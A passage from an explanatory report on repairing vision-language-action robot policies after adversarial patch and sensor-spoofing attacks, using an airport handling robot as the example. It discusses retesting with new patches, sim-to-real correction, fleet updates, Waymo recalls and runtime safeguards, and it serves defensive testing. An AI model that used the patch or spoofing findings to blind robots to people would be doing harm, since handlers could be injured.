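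Khor and Weng tested how well attacks predict performance, not whether retraining on failures corrects them. Their result is compatible with the recoveries on real arms, but it means that success under attack is not enough on its own to choose between two retrained policies.

### Telling a repair from memorisation

To check whether retraining worked, the tester should restart the patch search on the retrained weights, with at least as much effort as before. One of the methods should exploit a different weakness, since repeating EDPA would not have revealed the problem that AGSD did. For natural conditions, the tester can keep part of the range out of training. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does this, reporting separate tests for new runs with familiar kinds of camera movement and for camera positions outside the training range. Success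 on the first test alone may mean only that the policy has learned the training range.

The ordinary tasks that the gate repeats after retraining should include some that depend on whatever the training varied. For example, the robot should have to choose between objects that differ only in colour if the developers varied colour, or position something precisely if they moved the cameras. Kinds of disturbance that the retraining did not cover need their own tests, because *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* found that VLAs trained to withstand visual changes gained no protection against changes in instructions, actions or surroundings.

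Physical tests of a retrained policy should use a new patch, because an attacker who repeated the search might do more damage. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, SARF raised a real arm's average success with a patch present from 23% to 65%, close to the original policy's 72% without one. Zhang and colleagues report an increase from 20.3% to 48.5% with EDPA retraining and to 45.8% with the difference learned on other tasks. Each result comes from 100 trials per task, so the improvements are real. But the SARF trials used the same printed patch before and after retraining, and Zhang and colleagues describe new patches only for their simulated tests. Neither paper reports how well the retrained policies did on the real arm without a patch, so any loss of ordinary performance is unknown.

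For the robot at Haneda, the results might point to different next steps:

| Result after retraining | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Withstands the old patch but not a new one | The policy learned that pattern | Generate new patches throughout training |
| Withstands new patches in simulation but not in print | The simulated patch looks different from the real one | Correct the colours, lighting or camera model, then retrain |
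| Withstands printed patches but pushes the wrong container | The policy ignores colour | Keep hue fixed during training |
| Withstands new printed patches and does ordinary tasks as well as before | The repair works against the attacks tested | Repeat the whole gate |

More training won't fix some failures, because the images don't contain the information the policy needs. *WARP-VLA* (2026) describes a method that helped real robots cope with displaced wrist cameras, but the method can't fully compensate when the important part of the scene is hidden or out of view. If glare hides the handler completely, the developers need another sensor, a differently placed camera, or a rule that stops the robot when it can't see.

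## What can still be corrected after transfer?

Developers can still change a policy after copying it to a robot, because they keep the weights, the simulator and the training data. VicOne's claim that the simulation stage is often the only chance to correct a model therefore depends on what "too late" means.

Calling a perception error "too late to correct" after transfer may mean that nobody can change the model's weights. This is true for an airport that has bought a closed model, and for any robot whose manufacturer has gone out of business, but not for the developer. It may also mean that the correction takes more work, because someone has to collect data from real robots, repeat the tests and install a new version on every machine. Or it may mean that the robot has already hurt a handler. Retraining can't undo that injury, though it protects later handlers, and this is the best argument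 for testing early. Trials with a dummy after transfer can still prevent such injuries.

### Rebuilding a real failure in simulation

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) builds practice scenes around a single failure of a real robot. The robot plans with a learned model that predicts how each action will change the relations between objects, such as whether a capsule is inside a cup. In one failure, the model did not predict that capsules would move with the cups that held them, so the robot arranged the table wrongly.

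After each action, the program compares the predicted relations with those it observes. If they differ, it rebuilds the scene in a simulator from simple shapes and repeats the action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator can reproduce the failure and the model can learn from it. If the results differ, the program attributes the failure to the reality gap and does not try to correct it.

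For failures it can reproduce, the program generates 20 new scenes that keep the important relations, such as capsules in cups, but change the objects' positions. In each scene it looks for an action whose outcome the model is unsure about, as measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each possible outcome. For a relation that either holds or doesn't, H is about 0.69 if the model assigns 50% to each outcome and about 0.20 if it assigns 95% to one of them. The program searches for all 20 scenes at once and pushes similar ones apart so that they cover different versions of the problem.

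Training on these 20 scenes raised success at organising a table from 11% to 86% in simulation. Adding 2,000 examples that did not target the failure raised it to only 16%, and replanning after each failure raised it to 24%. The real robot succeeded about 80% of the time, but it was tested only ten times with each number of objects. Eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate between 44% and 97%.

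The method is less suited to perception faults. It corrects wrong predictions about objects the robot has seen properly, and its success rate fell when the researchers added noise to the robot's 3D scans. If a patch hid a handler from the object detector, the handler would be missing from both the predicted and the observed relations, and the program would find no failure to learn from. A person would have to notice the near miss and record it.

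### Adjusting the simulator from real experience

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, try to correct the simulator itself. They split the robot's next state into parts:

next state = f_ψ(s, a | e) + g_φ(s, a | e) + ε

The robot's current state is s, its action is a, and its surroundings are e. The simulator f has physical settings ψ, such as friction and mass. The term g covers effects the simulator leaves out, and ε is random noise. The method also estimates errors in the robot's map of the ground.

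Before deployment, a network trains on drives simulated with known settings and learns to infer which settings could have produced a given drive. On the real robot, it takes in the last two seconds of driving and outputs a range of plausible settings, because several combinations may produce the same movement. The policy then trains in parallel simulations with those settings. Each round of training takes 0.2 seconds on average, so the robot can adapt while it is working.

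Yu and Liu tested the method on a small four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle. Outdoors, on snow, mud and wet grass, the robot completed a figure-of-eight course in 70% of 27 runs. With a policy fine-tuned directly on real driving data, without the corrected simulator, it completed 26%. Both methods adapt the robot, so the difference does not measure improvement from before adaptation to after. Correcting the physical settings alone gave 52%. With 27 runs each, chance could explain the gap between 52% and 70%, so the outdoor benefit of also modelling the left-out effects and map errors is less certain than that of the whole method.

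The corrections change the map's ground height by up to 10 cm. They could help a robot that misjudges a kerb under snow, but they can't add a handler whom the cameras missed.

### Training on the robot itself

Developers can also skip the simulator. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm, teaching it to flip a model egg, plug in a string of lights and do six other tasks. They first trained π0.5 on demonstrations until it succeeded at least about 40% of the time. Then, at each step, π0.5 proposed several sequences of movements and a small second network suggested limited changes to them. Another network, trained on the robot's successes and failures, rated all the candidates, and the robot carried out the highest-rated one. A person could take over with a hand controller when the robot went wrong.

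After an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task, the arm succeeded in all 30 trials on each of the eight tasks, up from an average of 20.5. The true failure rate on any one task could still be as high as 9.5%, given only 30 trials. The 19 minutes also exclude the work people did to reset the scene between attempts on some tasks and to write a program to recognise success.

This takes much less effort than VicOne's warning about re-entering the training cycle suggests, but the tests varied the starting positions of objects, not patches or glare. The success check can also have perception faults. In a task with sweets, it identified them by pixel colour, so a coloured light might mislead both the check and the policy. Because the robot learns from its failures, a developer correcting its behaviour around people would have to use a dummy.

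*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot maker AgiBot trained one shared policy on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots as they performed eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. The robots sent their attempts and any human corrections to a central computer, which updated the policy and sent new versions back every 50 training steps. The average score was 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored data, and 0.95 after four hours of learning with the fleet.

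However, while the fleet was learning, the researchers froze the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions, and updated only the part that generates movements. This keeps the updates fast and preserves what the model has already learned about images, but it also preserves any weakness to patches in the frozen part. The movement part might learn to respond differently to the faulty signal, but it can't if the signal no longer distinguishes a handler from a wall. Correcting that would mean returning to the earlier stage, in which the researchers trained the whole model.

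*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to training fleets of up to 96 robots without further corrections from experts. A larger fleet encounters a rare condition sooner, but a bad update also reaches more robots.

### Updates to robots in service

Manufacturers already update humanoids remotely after sale. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) describes a November release focused on voice interaction, dancing, daily operations and coordination between robots. It does not show that manufacturers can correct a perception fault this way.

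Updating the software on every driverless car in a fleet doesn't always remove the fault. Waymo recalled its cars' software in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses, and it said the corrected version had reached the whole fleet by 17 November. Almost a year later, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents took place after the correction was in place. The correction may still have helped, because the count after it covers many more months and depends on how far the cars drove.

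Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026. They covered all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had already deployed an update for the hand signals but was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall that followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs.

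California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways days before the recalls, without waiting for the new software, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The ban kept the cars out of the situation in which the fault was most dangerous, though it did not change their perception.

### Corrections that leave the weights alone

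A restriction like California's can take effect in a day, while retraining and retesting may take months. Each correction of this kind contains only some perception faults:

| Correction | Can contain | Cannot contain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | Brief misreadings, because the robot moves less before the next image | A handler the robot never detects, though the blow may be weaker |
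| Separate laser scanner that stops the robot | A patch or glare that hides a person from the cameras | People outside the scanner's view; false laser returns; a choice of the wrong container |
| Run-time failure detection | Misreadings that make the robot's movements or results differ from what it expected | Misreadings that distort the expected and observed results in the same way |
| Narrower operating conditions | Faults tied to a condition that staff can recognise, such as rain at night | Patches in permitted conditions; triggers that nobody has identified |
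| Return to an earlier version | Faults that an update introduced | Faults that both versions share |

Speed limits have to take the load into account, because a speed at which the robot is fairly harmless can still make a container it pushes dangerous. A 35 kg robot walking at 2 metres per second has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 70 joules. A 1.5-tonne container moving at half a metre per second has about 188 joules, and it may keep rolling after the robot stops pushing.

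A scanner is useful only if its stop command bypasses the policy, and the same applies to software that keeps the robot a set distance from people. Yu and Liu point out that the guarantees of such safety methods depend on their assumptions, including what information is available about the robot's state and surroundings. If a patch causes the camera system to report the wrong position for the handler, and the software uses that position, it will keep the robot away from the wrong place.

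A different sensor can also be attacked. *Phantom Menace* (2025) simulates attacks that use ultrasound, lasers or electromagnetic waves, and finds that all four VLAs tested are vulnerable to some degree. The attacker can switch the signal on and off, so an inspector who arrives later may find nothing. If the robot uses both cameras and a scanner, the attacker has to falsify the readings of both at once, but heavy rain can disturb both even without an attack.

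Run-time detection has to balance missed faults against false alarms. Yu and Liu's detector compares recent movement with normal movement. In simulated tests, it caught 97% of abnormal two-second periods on flat ground, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 80% on rough ground, with a false alarm rate of up to 7%. An hour contains 1,800 such periods, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly about 18 times an hour on flat ground and up to 126 times on rough ground. The detector flagged all 2,160 real drives with the broken axle, but every real drive had that fault, so they can't be used to measure its false alarm rate. This kind of detector may miss slow changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, because one period differs little from the next.

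Operators can avoid running the robot on wet nights only if a weather station, a supervisor or another source outside the policy determines when a night is wet. Glare that hides a handler is harder to avoid because the robot may be unable to detect it.

Engineers can restore an earlier version only if they kept a copy. In Yu and Liu's method, every round of learning starts from the current weights, so a robot that has adapted to snow does not automatically regain its old behaviour on dry ground. They suggest keeping separate policies for different conditions. Restoring an earlier version also brings back any faults that the update fixed, and that version may not suit a camera installed since then.

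### What can change at each moment

The options narrow gradually between building the twin and putting robots to work:

| Moment | What can still change | Who can change it | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin built | Scene, camera model, choice and position of sensors, list of attacks | Developer, with access to the operator's site | Comparison of the twin with new photographs |
| Policy in training | Weights, training data, range of domain randomisation | Developer | New patch searches, random runs and ordinary tasks on the new weights |
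| Policy accepted | Weights, at the cost of a new gate; speed limits; operating conditions | Developer for weights; developer and operator together for the rest | Whole gate for new weights; fresh random runs for new limits or conditions |
| First physical trials | All of these, plus the simulator's settings, based on real measurements | Developer and test team | The failed case on hardware; simulated tests that the new settings affect; whole gate for new weights |
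| Robots in service | Weights, through an update; limits; extra sensors; conditions; installed version | Manufacturer for weights; operator for conditions and, where the robot allows it, limits and sensors | Whole gate for new weights, then trials on one robot; stopping tests for a new sensor; known faults for an earlier version |

Moving a sensor is easy while the robot exists only in simulation. Once the policy has trained on images from a certain height and angle, moving the camera changes every image it receives, so a hardware fix can also require retraining the policy.

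This scheme works poorly with continuous learning. If a fleet receives a new policy every 50 training steps, nobody can run thousands of simulated tests and a physical spot check on each version. The developer can instead let a few supervised robots learn, then freeze one version, test it and send only that version to the rest if it passes. Automating the tests makes this less work to repeat. The Robot Report describes a free VicOne extension for Isaac Sim with attack scenarios that developers can rerun when a robot's software, sensors or models change. Rerunning a fixed set of scenarios can catch the return of an old fault, but it can't replace a new search for adversarial patches.

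### When the owner cannot retrain the robot

An airport that buys a closed model is in roughly the position VicOne describes. It can't search the weights for a fault or train the model on its own near misses, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to do either.

Some methods change a policy's behaviour without changing its weights, but they need some access to the model. *VLRLA* (2026) gives the policy a record of its earlier attempts and the rewards they earned, so that it can choose better actions next time. This requires a model built to accept such a record and a reliable way to score each attempt. DSRL instead adjusts the random noise from which some policies generate their movements. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, it averaged 19 successes in 30 over four tasks, against 18.8 for the unadjusted policy. DSRL can select among movements the model already tends to make, but it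 has little ability to add new ones.

The owner has more control over the workplace than over the robot. If glare on a shiny container hides the handlers, the airport can cover the container with matt film, move the lamp or keep people out of that area. If the policy overlooks dull vests, the airport can issue bright ones. Staff can check containers for unfamiliar stickers before a shift. These measures work only for causes that someone has identified, and each change needs its own test, since matt film that removes the glare might also make the container harder to find.

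To identify the causes of near misses, the owner needs the robot's camera images, commands and software version from each one. The owner may also be able to test the model by sending it images and observing its actions, which was enough for Han and colleagues to find strong adversarial patches. But a contract can forbid such tests, and some robots may not expose the necessary data.

The airport therefore has to settle these matters before it buys the robot. The contract can give it access to the logs, permission to test, a deadline for correcting dangerous faults, and notice of every update. The airport also needs the right to delay an update until someone has repeated the gate, and to keep the previous version in case the new one is worse. Otherwise, an automatic update could make its test results out of date. If the manufacturer stops providing updates, the airport can still restrict or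 retire the robot, but there may be no one who can correct its perception.
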